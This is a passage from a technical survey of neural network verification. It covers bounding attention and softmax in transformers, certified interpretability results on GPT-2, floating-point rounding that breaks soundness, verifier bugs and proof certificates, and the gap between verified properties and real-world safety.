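Language models and many recent image models are transformers. A transformer represents its input as a sequence of tokens, such as words or patches of an image, with a vector for each token. Its attention layers let the tokens exchange information. From each token's vector, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of three matrices Q, K and V. It then calculates:

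```
scores  = Q Kᵀ / √d        (d is the length of a query)
weights = softmax(scores)  (separately for each row)
output  = weights · V
```

The attention weights determine how much each token takes from every other token. An attention layer multiplies uncertain values by each other, first when it computes the scores and again when it computes the output, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies uncertain values by fixed weights, which is linear.

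Suppose a query entry q lies between qmin and qmax, and a key entry k lies between kmin and kmax. Neither q - qmin nor kmax - k can be negative, so their product can't be either. Multiplying out (q - qmin)(kmax - k) ≥ 0 gives

qk ≤ kmax q + qmin k - qmin kmax.

The right-hand side is a plane, since it is linear in q and k. Swapping the roles of the two ends gives a second upper plane, and two lower planes follow in the same way. If q and k both lie between -1 and 1, the upper planes are q - k + 1 and k - q + 1:

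| (q, k) | Product qk | First plane | Second plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, -1) | -1 | 3 | -1 |
| (-1, 1) | -1 | -1 | 3 |
| (-1, -1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Either plane alone can be too high by 4. The smaller of the two is at most 1 too high, but the minimum of two planes is not linear, so plain bound propagation can't use it. In general, if q can move by r in either direction and k by s, the largest error is 4rs for a single plane and rs for the minimum. An attention score in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, adds up 64 such products, and their errors also add up.

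Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, write the minimum with a ReLU, as an earlier section did for "or" conditions. If U1 and U2 are the two planes, then

min(U1, U2) = U1 - ReLU(U1 - U2).

A verifier can relax this artificial ReLU like any other. Replacing it with its lower line of slope α gives the upper bound (1 - α)U1 + αU2, so every weighted average of the two planes is a valid upper bound. In the example, α = 1/2 gives the constant bound qk ≤ 1, which exceeds the true value by at most 2. One version of the method chooses α by a simple rule, and another optimises it as α-CROWN optimises slopes.

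They tested both versions on 1,400 robustness problems for ten small text classifiers, including TinyBERT, a compressed language model. For most of the problems, their bounds were more precise than those of the best earlier method, which uses a single fixed plane, but slower to compute.

### Softmax and normalisation

Softmax divides by a total, so each weight depends on all the scores in its row, and the verifier has to enclose both an exponential and a division. *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* by Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025) describes ordinary zonotopes as too limited to capture softmax precisely. Zonotopes with added constraints and on/off variables can capture it, but existing versions need a MILP solver to extract bounds, which takes exponential time. Winninger et al. propose replacing the solver with Lagrangian duality, which generalises the duality that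 turned LPs into matrix products.

One property of softmax helps the verifier: the weights always add up to 1. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with three tokens:

```
first weight:   between 0.5 and 0.7
second weight:  between 0.3 and 0.5
third weight:   between 0.2 and 0.4
```

To prove that the first token always gets the most attention, a verifier has to rule out a tie at 0.5 between the first two tokens, which the intervals alone allow. The weights must sum to 1, and their lower limits already do, so the only possible weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first token therefore leads by at least 0.2.

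Most language models also normalise each token's vector between layers. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so the verifier must divide by another uncertain quantity. The squares of the d normalised entries add up to d, or slightly less because of a small constant that prevents division by zero. Since the entries also have a mean of zero, none of them can exceed √(d - 1) in size. This limit holds however loose the earlier bounds were, so errors can't grow forever. But it is too weak to prove much, because for GPT-2's vectors of 768 entries it is about 27.7, while a typical entry has a size of about 1.

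The competition's vision transformers avoid this problem by replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is affine after training because it then uses fixed averages from training. The networks are also small, with two or three layers and three attention heads (copies of the attention calculation) in each layer. They classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

### Proofs about parts of language models

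Recent work on language models mostly verifies individual parts. Much of it comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Researchers in this field often observe an attention head on particular inputs and then describe what it does. A verifier can check whether the description holds for every input in a small region.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues applied a verifier to the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. They examined two attention heads in its first layer that earlier researchers had identified as finding repeated words. For 60 sentences in which a name appears twice, the verifier checked whether the second occurrence still attends most to the same token when every entry of every token's vector changes by up to ε.

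| Head | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% proved | 95% proved |
| 1 | 1.7% proved | 0% proved |

At ε = 0.002, no proof succeeded for either head. On the unaltered sentences, head 10 finds the repeated name in all 60 cases and head 1 in 36. The heads therefore differ much more in verified stability than in ordinary behaviour.

They also checked circuits, which are groups of parts that work together, by requiring every head in the group to be stable at the same time. The published pair passed on only one of the 60 sentences at the smallest radius. Another pair in the same layer passed on all 60 at ε = 0.001 and on 54 at 0.002.

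The regions have a radius of 0.001 to 0.002, which by the study's calibration is only 3% to 7% of the change needed to turn a token into its nearest neighbour. Each region contains only the original sentence, so even a perfect certificate doesn't cover replacing one word with a synonym.

The results for deeper layers are also weaker as proofs. The method approximates the earlier layers by a linear function plus an error term, which avoids carrying a growing set through every layer. This error has a guaranteed limit, but the experiments instead use an estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. For GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases, while random tests and attacks failed to break 90.9%. Each input took about 45 minutes.

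Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verify a different kind of claim. Individual neurons in a language model often respond to many unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to express a layer's values in terms of readable features. One common type, the sparse autoencoder, reconstructs the original values from only a few features at a time. Conclusions drawn from the features are reliable only if the reconstruction is accurate.

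To check this, Ladner and Althoff combine the original part and its replacement into a single network that outputs their difference. They prove an upper limit on this difference over a box of internal values, and use attacks to find a lower limit on the largest difference. In an early layer of GPT-2, they proved that the autoencoder's error typically stays below 1 in every entry. Replacing words with synonyms changes the model's own values by similar amounts, so this error is not especially small. The error grows in later layers, and loose bounds don't fully explain the growth, because the attacks also find larger errors there.

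These components are wide but shallow, which makes them well suited to verification. GPT-2's autoencoder has 24,576 hidden neurons, with input and output vectors of 768 entries. Carrying a zonotope through its hidden layer would require a matrix with more than 600 million entries. Since there is only one nonlinear layer, Ladner and Althoff can instead merge the matrices on either side into one with 768 rows and columns. Verifying one component took a median of about 1.4 minutes per input on a laptop GPU. The method also worked on components of Meta's 1.2-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 1B.

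Retraining the autoencoder with a zonotope-based loss reduced the proved error by about 90%. Even then, the verifier could guarantee that only two or three of the 20 most active features would stay among the top 20 throughout the region.

### From components to whole models

Ladner and Althoff state that current verifiers do not scale to the full model. Each of their proofs starts from a box built around internal values that the model produced on sample inputs, but this box may not contain every value that the earlier layers could produce. One could instead propagate a set of inputs through all the earlier attention layers, but the resulting set is often too large to prove anything useful.

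One proposal is to verify the model one block at a time, where a block is an attention layer and the ordinary layers that follow it. If the proved output range of each block lies inside the input box of the next, the separate proofs combine into one for the whole model. The input boxes are still too small for this. At the sixth layer of GPT-2, they would have to be about five times as large, and larger boxes give looser bounds. Retraining some blocks to make them more stable might close the gap.

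Other groups are working towards the same goal. Ladner and colleagues list ZonoGPT, which NeuralSAT's developers proposed in September 2026 for verifying large GPT models. Ladner and Althoff also cite a method that finds circuits with provable guarantees, but so far only in vision models.

Even a better verifier cannot prove a false property. Replacing a single word with a synonym changes GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases, so proving robustness to all such replacements would first require a more stable model.

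The leading companies don't publish the sizes of their models, but some open-weight models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2 (2025), have about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 8,000 times as many as the smallest GPT-2 and 13 million times as many as the competition's vision transformers. The number of inputs is also an obstacle. Even in the smallest GPT-2, a text of 1,000 tokens enters the first layer as 768,000 numbers, five times as many as in the VGG16 benchmark, and then passes through 12 attention layers.

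## When a proof does not hold for the deployed network

The proofs in the previous sections are about networks that compute with real numbers. Deployed networks have limited precision and round the result of nearly every operation, so a property proved for the mathematical function can be false for the program that runs. A proof can also be wrong because the verifier has a bug, which is a separate problem with its own remedies.

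### Rounding and the order of operations

Networks commonly use single precision, a 32-bit format that keeps 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100,000,000, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect:

```
(100,000,000 + 1) - 100,000,000 = 0
(100,000,000 - 100,000,000) + 1 = 1
```

In real arithmetic both lines equal 1. A neuron in a wide layer adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and its output can depend on the order of the additions in the same way.

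A processor that adds from left to right always uses the same order, but a GPU usually splits a long sum into parts, sums the parts in parallel and combines the results. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, list other factors that affect the order, including the linear algebra library, the machine learning framework and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together). The result can also change between runs. *TAO* (2025) attributes this variation to parallel sums, the merging of several operations into one GPU program, and scheduling. Some libraries enforce reproducible results, but they are slower and take more engineering effort.

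The network file does not fully define what the network computes. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the ONNX format has no formal semantics. Its documentation describes convolution in a single sentence, without a mathematical definition.

### How much rounding matters

Rounding can't break the property in the running example, because the three additions that produce y have a combined error of less than a millionth and the property has a slack of 0.5. The risk is with properties that hold only narrowly. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such cases and found inputs that showed two verifiers to be unsound.

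One might expect a looser method to be safer, because its caution leaves room for rounding errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a certifier that accepts an input if its margin exceeds Lε, where L is an upper bound on the margin's Lipschitz constant. The certifier computes in exact fractions and has itself been formally verified. Murray still found false certificates for all three image classifiers tested, although only at very small radii:

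| Precision of the network | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.0004 to 0.009 |
| 32-bit (single) | 0.00000004 to 0.000002 |
| 64-bit (double) | 10^-16 to 5 × 10^-15 |

An attack on the certified test images found no false certificates at the radii normally used for these classifiers, which are Euclidean distances from 0.141 to 0.3. The practical risk for ordinary single-precision networks therefore seems small, but the real-number proof does not establish this. There are also networks whose actual behaviour differs from their verified behaviour on ordinary inputs.

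Szász and colleagues conclude that a verifier can be sound for a network's mathematical function without being sound for the deployed network. None of the eight verifiers they tested, including β-CROWN, DeepPoly and Tjeng and colleagues' MILP tool, was sound for the deployed network. They expect that any verifier that is will need strong assumptions about where the network runs, such as a fixed and known order of operations. The problem is most serious when a network comes from a supplier the user has no reason to trust.

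### Outward rounding and its cost

A verifier's own calculations round as well. The standard remedy is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the exact value stays in between. Applied to the sum above, it gives:

```
(100,000,000 + 1) - 100,000,000:
    [100,000,000, 100,000,008] - 100,000,000 = [0, 8]
(100,000,000 - 100,000,000) + 1:
    [0, 0] + 1 = [1, 1]
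```

Both intervals contain the exact answer, 1. But if the verifier uses the second order and the deployed network uses the first, the network outputs 0, which is outside the verifier's interval. Szász and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the order is unknown. If the verifier follows the network's order, precision and rounding rule, its interval will contain the network's output. The same limits apply to zonotopes and CROWN, which also add numbers in some order. Sorting the numbers by size first does not help, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

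Classical error analysis gives a cruder bound that holds for every order of addition. The error in adding n numbers is at most about (n - 1)u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2^-24 in single precision. For the three numbers above, this bound is about 24, although the actual error is at most 1.

Murray uses classical error analysis to extend the Lipschitz certificate. The new test requires the margin to exceed Lε + D, where D limits how far rounding can move the margin anywhere in the region. GPUPoly, the GPU verifier described earlier, instead adds a rounding error to each product during bound propagation. The table gives the share of test images that each tool proved robust and the network classified correctly:

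| Dataset | Murray, real numbers | Murray, single precision | GPUPoly, real numbers | GPUPoly, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.40% | 95.17% | 97.09% | 90.46% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.54% | 78.47% | 49.43% | 0.02% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (letters and digits) | 71.25% | 68.33% | 54.54% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 41.26% | 0.02% |

The tools used regions of different shapes, so comparing the two columns for each tool is more useful than comparing one tool with another. Murray's method adds its error term once, to the final margin, whereas GPUPoly's errors build up with the network's depth and width. A more generous version of GPUPoly, which did its own calculations in double precision and left out some of the network's rounding, still proved only 3.00% on CIFAR-10. Measuring the network's rounding errors first, by running it in double precision,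 raises Murray's CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%.

Neither tool lost any proofs for networks that run in double precision, but neither proved anything for 16-bit networks. On CIFAR-10, this is because the error analysis requires n × u to be below 1, and with 3,072 inputs and u = 2^-11 it is 1.5. Many accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, which should allow much better bounds. Murray leaves that case to future work.

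### Verifying the code, or computing with integers

Another remedy is to verify the program that implements the network. Verifiers for C code can follow each floating-point operation in the order the program performs it, and so detect effects that a real-number proof misses. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the activation x/(|x| + 1). For real numbers it never decreases as x grows, but in single precision it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029. Adding 1 to the larger x gives a number just above 16, where single-precision numbers are twice as far apart as near 15, so the denominator is rounded up by enough to lower the result.

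Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 such programs, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct answer on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%, so roughly one in five of the answers they gave was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Even a successful proof would cover only the C program, not a GPU library that runs the same network.

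Quantised networks store weights and activations as small integers. Integer addition is exact, so the order of addition does not affect the result unless the total overflows. The product of two 8-bit integers has a magnitude of at most 16,384, so a 32-bit total can hold the sum of 131,071 such products. Rounding then occurs only when the program scales the total back to 8 bits, and a verifier can model that step exactly. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known limit, as a possible way to make verification sound for deployed networks.

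The quantised network is a different function from the original, so it needs its own proof. Its rounding steps create jumps, which convex relaxations approximate loosely. The competition's traffic-sign benchmark uses an extreme form of quantisation, in which weights or activations can only be +1 or -1. No tool proved any of its 45 properties, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. At most nine could therefore have been proved, so the result is weak evidence about how hard such proofs are.

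### Bugs in verifiers

A wrong formula or a mishandled layer can produce a false proof even with exact arithmetic. Such errors are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer for most difficult problems. Two of the competition's benchmarks therefore use problems constructed to have known answers.

SoundnessBench contains planted counterexamples. Its 2026 version has 60 problems and uses only common layer types so that most tools can read the networks.

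The other is SAT ReLU, a set of 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables each. Half of the formulas are satisfiable. One output of each network shows whether the formula is true, and a second rejects fractional inputs. A counterexample exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

Ladner and colleagues count the incorrect or unsupported answers in the main track of the 2026 competition:

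| Tool | Incorrect or unsupported | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, 661 in safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54), three others (4) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | Distorted digits (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |
| Bright, NNV, n2v, PyRAT, Vibecheck | 0 | - |

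These counts combine false proofs with counterexamples that were missing or failed the organisers' check, so a high count does not necessarily mean a tool's proofs are unreliable. Agate's developer explains that a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples the tool wrote out.

With a penalty of 150 points for each wrong answer, even rare errors can sharply lower a tool's score. On safeNLP, NeuralSAT earned 9,630 points for 963 correct answers but lost 12,900 for 86 wrong ones, so it scored zero on that benchmark. α,β-CROWN settled 59 of the 60 SoundnessBench problems and Vibecheck settled 53, but α,β-CROWN placed second because it gave one wrong answer.

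A low count of wrong answers is weak evidence of soundness, because on most benchmarks the organisers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. For example, SobolBox estimates the output range from samples and local searches, so its "proved" answers are not proofs, as its developer acknowledges. It still received credit for 204 of them, and only two of its answers counted as wrong.

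Developers can also look for bugs directly. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that every value lies within the computed bounds. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, Gu, Singh and Singh (2025) check the relaxation rules. They have a language model propose a rule for an activation function, and accept it only after an SMT solver has proved it valid for all bounds. This produced a rule for HardSigmoid, a piecewise linear approximation of the sigmoid, for which they knew of no generally valid DeepPoly rule. The check excludes wrong formulas, but the rest of the verifier can still contain mistakes.

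### Checking counterexamples without tolerance

Rounding also complicates checking counterexamples, because a tool and the organisers' reference program may compute slightly different outputs for the same input. Earlier competitions therefore accepted counterexamples that violated the specification's constraints by a small tolerance. In the running example, "y is at most 2" is true, but with an input tolerance of 0.0001 a tool could submit (1.0001, 0), where y = 2.0002. The organisers might then have to accept both a proof and a counterexample for the same property.

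Since 2026, the input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing ONNX files, and apply these rules:

| Result of the reference run | Points | Overrules a "proved" answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Output violates the property exactly | 10 | Yes |
| Output violates it only with a tolerance of 0.0001 | 10 | No |
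| Neither | -150 | No |

The input (1.0001, 0) now fails. A tool that submits (1, 0), where y is exactly 2, would still earn full points although the property is true, but its submission could no longer make another tool lose points for a correct proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The reference run also uses floating-point arithmetic, so a borderline verdict can depend on the software version.

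### Certificates for proofs

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but when a verifier reports only that a property is proved, users have to trust it. Some verifiers therefore also produce a certificate of the proof, which a much simpler program can check.

The certificates rely on Farkas' lemma, which is closely related to LP duality. By this lemma, a system of linear inequalities Mv ≤ q has no solution exactly when there are multipliers λ ≥ 0 with λM = 0 and λ·q < 0. One direction is easy to prove, because if such multipliers exist, any solution v would give the contradiction 0 = λMv ≤ λ·q < 0.

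Take the case of the running example in which both neurons are on, so y = 2x1. A violation would require two inequalities to hold together:

```
-2x1 ≤ -2.5      (y is at least 2.5)      multiplier 1
  x1 ≤ 1         (input limit)            multiplier 2
---------------------------------
   0 ≤ -0.5
```

The multipliers 1 and 2 are the whole certificate. Finding them may require an LP solver, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

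For a complete proof, the verifier outputs its search tree with a certificate at every leaf. The earlier proof of the running example had three leaves:

| Leaf | Inequalities | Multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 ≤ 0 | a2 ≥ 2.5, a2 ≤ (x1 - x2)/2 + 1, x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≥ -1 | 1, 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 0 ≤ -0.5 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 ≥ 2.5, x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 ≤ -0.5 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 2x1 ≥ 2.5, x1 ≤ 1 | 1, 2 | 0 ≤ -0.5 |

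The checker needs to confirm three things. Each split must cover both signs of the same neuron, so that no input is missing. The inequalities at each leaf, including any bounds l and u used in a triangle relaxation, must follow from the network, the input region and the splits above that leaf. Finally, each sum must be a contradiction. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose its splits or solved its LPs.

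Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, produces certificates of this type. It writes the linear constraints at a leaf as equations Av = 0, with lower and upper limits on each variable. A certificate is a vector w with one multiplier per equation. Every solution must satisfy wAv = 0, so if the largest value of wAv within the limits is negative, there is no solution. This form tolerates small errors in the multipliers. In the two-inequality example, a multiplier of 1.99 instead of 2 would give -0.01x1 ≤ -0.51, which still contradicts x1 ≤ 1.

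Marabou's original checker was a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic, so it could have bugs and rounding errors. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote it with exact arithmetic in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. They proved in Imandra that whenever the new checker accepts a certificate, the constraints have no solution. On two benchmarks, the new checker took on average 4.56 to 4.76 times as long as the original verification and checking.

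Proof size may become a bigger obstacle than time. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and five outputs, which gives 605 equations in Marabou's encoding. Storing one eight-byte number per equation takes about 5 kilobytes per leaf, so a proof with a million leaves would take about 5 gigabytes. Storing exact fractions could take more space. Better relaxations shorten proofs by reducing the number of leaves, but no certificate format can keep every proof short unless NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt.

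Ladner and colleagues name mandatory certificates for "proved" answers as a longer-term goal of the competition. The fastest verifiers may not need a new kind of search to produce them, since β-CROWN's slopes and split multipliers already amount to a dual solution for each case. The verifiers would have to save these numbers and justify the bounds l and u. The certificates would still apply to networks computed in real-number arithmetic, so checking them would expose a verifier's bugs and rounding errors, but not the effects of rounding in the deployed network.

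## What a verified property says about safety

A verifier can prove that every input in X gives an output in Y. To conclude that a car or a chatbot containing the network is safe, one needs three more premises:

1. Outputs in Y are all that safety requires of the network.
2. X contains every input that the network will meet.
3. The model of the surroundings is right, so the outputs have the effects one expects.

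The system is safe if these hold and the proof applies to the program that actually runs, but the verifier checks none of the three conditions.

### A car in a cross-wind

*Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, gives an example small enough to follow from the network's output to the car's position on the road. A car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide while the wind pushes it sideways. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line. At each time step, a small network takes the last two readings and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity. The claim is that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 per step and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25.

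Let m1 and m2 be the previous and current readings, and v the network's output. The property to verify is that whenever m1 and m2 both lie between -3.25 and 3.25,

|v + 2m2 - m1| < 1.25.

To see why this is enough, let p1, p2 and p3 be the previous, current and next positions, e1 and e2 the sensor errors, w the shift in wind speed, and k the value of v + 2m2 - m1. In each step the car moves by its own velocity plus the wind speed. Its next move therefore equals its last move, p2 - p1, plus v + w:

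```
p3 = p2 + (p2 - p1) + v + w
   = 2p2 - p1 + (m1 - 2m2 + k) + w
   = e1 - 2e2 + k + w          (since m1 = p1 + e1, m2 = p2 + e2)

|p3| < 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 + 1 = 3
```

The car stays less than 3 metres from the centre, so it is still on the road. The next reading is then within 3.25 metres, and the property applies again at the following step. Daggitt and colleagues proved the step-by-step argument in the proof assistant Agda and used the verifier Marabou to check the network's property.

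Here the calculation also establishes the first two premises, that the inequality is enough to keep the car on the road and that the readings never leave the verified region. The only remaining assumption is that the limits on the wind and the sensor error are correct. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.5, the same calculation gives 3.75, and the car may leave the road even though the proof about the network is still valid.

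### Properties without a formula

The car's property comes from a calculation about motion. Nobody has a comparable formula for "there is a pedestrian in this image" or "this answer contains no harmful advice". Verifiers therefore mostly prove properties that are easy to state, for example that small changes to the pixels don't change the label. Cordeiro and colleagues call such properties geometric because they refer to the shape of the data rather than its meaning.

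A network that gives the same output for every image is perfectly stable, even though it can't detect pedestrians. Requiring the correct label at each reference image rules this network out, but a person then has to label each of those images.

Stability can also be the wrong property to require. A classifier has to change its label somewhere, and inputs on either side of that boundary may differ very little. Confidence-based robustness, a newer property that Cordeiro and colleagues describe, therefore allows the label to change near the boundary.

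*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) discusses how to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts, so a formula would need a very detailed model of the world. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases.

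A specification written in logic can use a trained network to decide whether a concept such as "harm" applies. Dalrymple and colleagues place this approach at level 4 on a scale from 0 (no specification) to 7 (a complete encoding of everything people might want). It makes the property precise, but the proof covers only what this second network classifies as harm, and that network can have adversarial examples of its own.

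Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental and not just practical, partly by proving that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. The proof seems weak as a practical objection, since verifying ReLU networks is also NP-hard and tools still solve thousands of these problems. The lack of a formula defining "pedestrian" is a more immediate obstacle.

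### Boxes of vectors and sets of sentences

Every point in a box of pixel values is an image, even if a strange one. But a language classifier first turns a sentence into a vector, called its embedding, and most vectors in the surrounding space don't correspond to any sentence. There is also no general way to turn a vector back into a sentence, so people can't easily tell what a verified region contains. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) calls this mismatch between vectors and meanings the embedding gap.

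The competition's safeNLP benchmark has this gap because boxes in its 30-dimensional input space represent sets of paraphrases. In one of Casadio and colleagues' tasks, a classifier must recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, a question that proposed laws would require the chatbot to answer truthfully. To build a box, they start with a sentence such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", generate six variants by changing words, embed all seven, and use the smallest and largest value of each coordinate as the box's bounds. A verifier then tries to prove that the classifier gives every vector in the box the same label.

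One reason a successful proof can be of little use is that the box may contain hardly any sentences besides those used to build it. Casadio and colleagues measure this by generating new paraphrases and calculating the share that fall inside the verified boxes, which they call generalisability. Larger boxes contain more new sentences but are harder to verify. A verifier could prove every box even if no unseen sentence lies in any of them, so α,β-CROWN's perfect score on safeNLP doesn't show how many real questions its proofs cover.

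Second, the box may contain sentences with a different meaning. When asked to rephrase a question about whether the user was chatting to a human, the language model Vicuna produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer about the chatbot's identity. If the new question's vector lies in the verified box, the proof guarantees that the classifier misclassifies it.

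Better boxes reduce both problems. Boxes built around paraphrases were easier to verify and contained more new sentences than boxes around single sentences with equal width in every dimension, partly because of their size and shape. Casadio and colleagues also rotate the boxes to fit the data and shrink them to exclude known sentences from the other class. The convex hull of the paraphrases would fit more tightly, but the time needed to compute it for p points in 30 dimensions grows like p^15. These checks all rely on samples of sentences, so they test the link between a box and a meaning but do not prove it.

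A system can at least detect when the second premise fails, because checking whether a vector lies in a box is quick. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes certifying a main controller, a monitor that runs alongside it and a backup controller as a single system. If an input falls outside the verified regions, the backup takes over. This works for a machine with a safe fallback, such as stopping, but it doesn't help when a sentence's vector lies inside the box but its meaning differs from that of the sentences the box is meant to contain.

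### Controllers in a feedback loop

When a network controls a machine, its output changes its next input, so a proof about a single output isn't enough. The usual method starts with a set of states and bounds the controller's outputs for that set. It then uses the equations of motion to enclose all states the machine could be in at the next control step, and repeats. The resulting reachable sets must not include any unsafe states. Each set is slightly too large and is the starting point for the next step, so the errors can build up, as they do from layer to layer in a network.

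Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compared four tools on 12 problems of this kind:

| System | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Keep a safe distance for 5 s after the car ahead brakes | All four tools proved it within 3.2 s |
| Robot, ordinary training | Avoid an obstacle and reach a goal | CORA took 412 s, CROWN-Reach 135 s |
| Robot, trained on sets of states | Same | CORA took 2.3 s, CROWN-Reach 22 s |
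| Quadrotor | Reach a given altitude and stay there | CORA took 33 s, CROWN-Reach 3,466 s |
| Aeroplane | Keep position and angles within limits | Three tools found counterexamples |
| Spacecraft docking | Keep below a speed limit that depends on distance | No tool proved it |

CORA's simulations of the docking spacecraft looked stable, but the reachable sets it computed grew too large to be useful. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor property only for a starting region 100 times narrower in each direction than the original. All the controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

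The third premise matters most in a problem called VerticalCAS, a set of nine networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder and is descending towards it. It must not come within 100 feet vertically during the first ten seconds, whichever of the permitted accelerations the pilot chooses. Two of the tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, simplified this by assuming that the pilot follows a fixed rule:

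| Initial descent | Pilot always picks the middle acceleration | Pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | Proved | Counterexample |
| 25.5 ft/s | Counterexample | Counterexample |
| 28.5 ft/s | Counterexample | Counterexample |

The two columns of the second row use the same networks and starting positions and differ only in the assumed pilot. Even the result in the first row doesn't prove the original requirement, which allows the pilot to choose differently at each step.

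The assumed timing of a controller can also reverse a result. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into a given range, assuming that the controller updates its output every 0.05 seconds and holds it constant in between. The fourth, immrax, can only model a controller that reacts continuously, and under that assumption the same controller fails.

Reachable sets cover a limited period. A Lyapunov function can show that a system stays safe forever. It assigns each state x a number V(x) that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. Suppose that a state x between -1 and 1 changes to x + u in each step, and a network with two ReLUs computes

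u = ReLU(-x)/2 - ReLU(x)/2 = -x/2.

With V(x) = |x|, each step halves V, so x approaches 0 and never leaves the region. In general, one combines the controller, the equations of motion and V into a single network and proves that V decreases at every state in the region except the target. This is an ordinary verification problem that covers only one step, however long the system runs.

Ladner and colleagues describe a Lyapunov benchmark for a quadrotor in which a small ReLU network, trained to approximate the quadrotor's motion, replaces the equations of motion. This makes verification easier, but the proof applies only to the approximation. Extending it to the original equations would also require a proven bound on the approximation error.

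### Use in aviation

The first two premises hold best when a network has a few physical inputs and engineers have already written down what it must do, as in collision avoidance. The designers of the ACAS Xu software wrote its properties themselves, and each one covers a whole class of encounters. The third premise is still needed, because a correct advisory keeps aircraft apart only if pilots and aircraft respond as expected.

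The aerospace company Collins contributed a benchmark for networks that estimate how much longer a component, such as a bearing or a pump, will last. Some properties require the estimate to lie in an expected range for given sensor readings. Others concern monotonicity, or robustness when 2 to 16 readings change by 5% to 40%. According to the benchmark's description, manufacturers need high-assurance verification to get approval for safety-critical functions based on machine learning, and showing that a trained model is correct and robust is a crucial step towards ruling out unintended behaviour. In 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and Collins published a joint study on formal methods for such networks. The study examined how proofs could contribute to certification, but did not approve a network for flight.

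### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of argument to advanced AI. Their "guaranteed safe" systems have three parts that closely match the premises: a specification of acceptable effects, a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, and a verifier that guarantees the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. They consider tests insufficient for powerful systems, and point out that users bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of prior evaluation.

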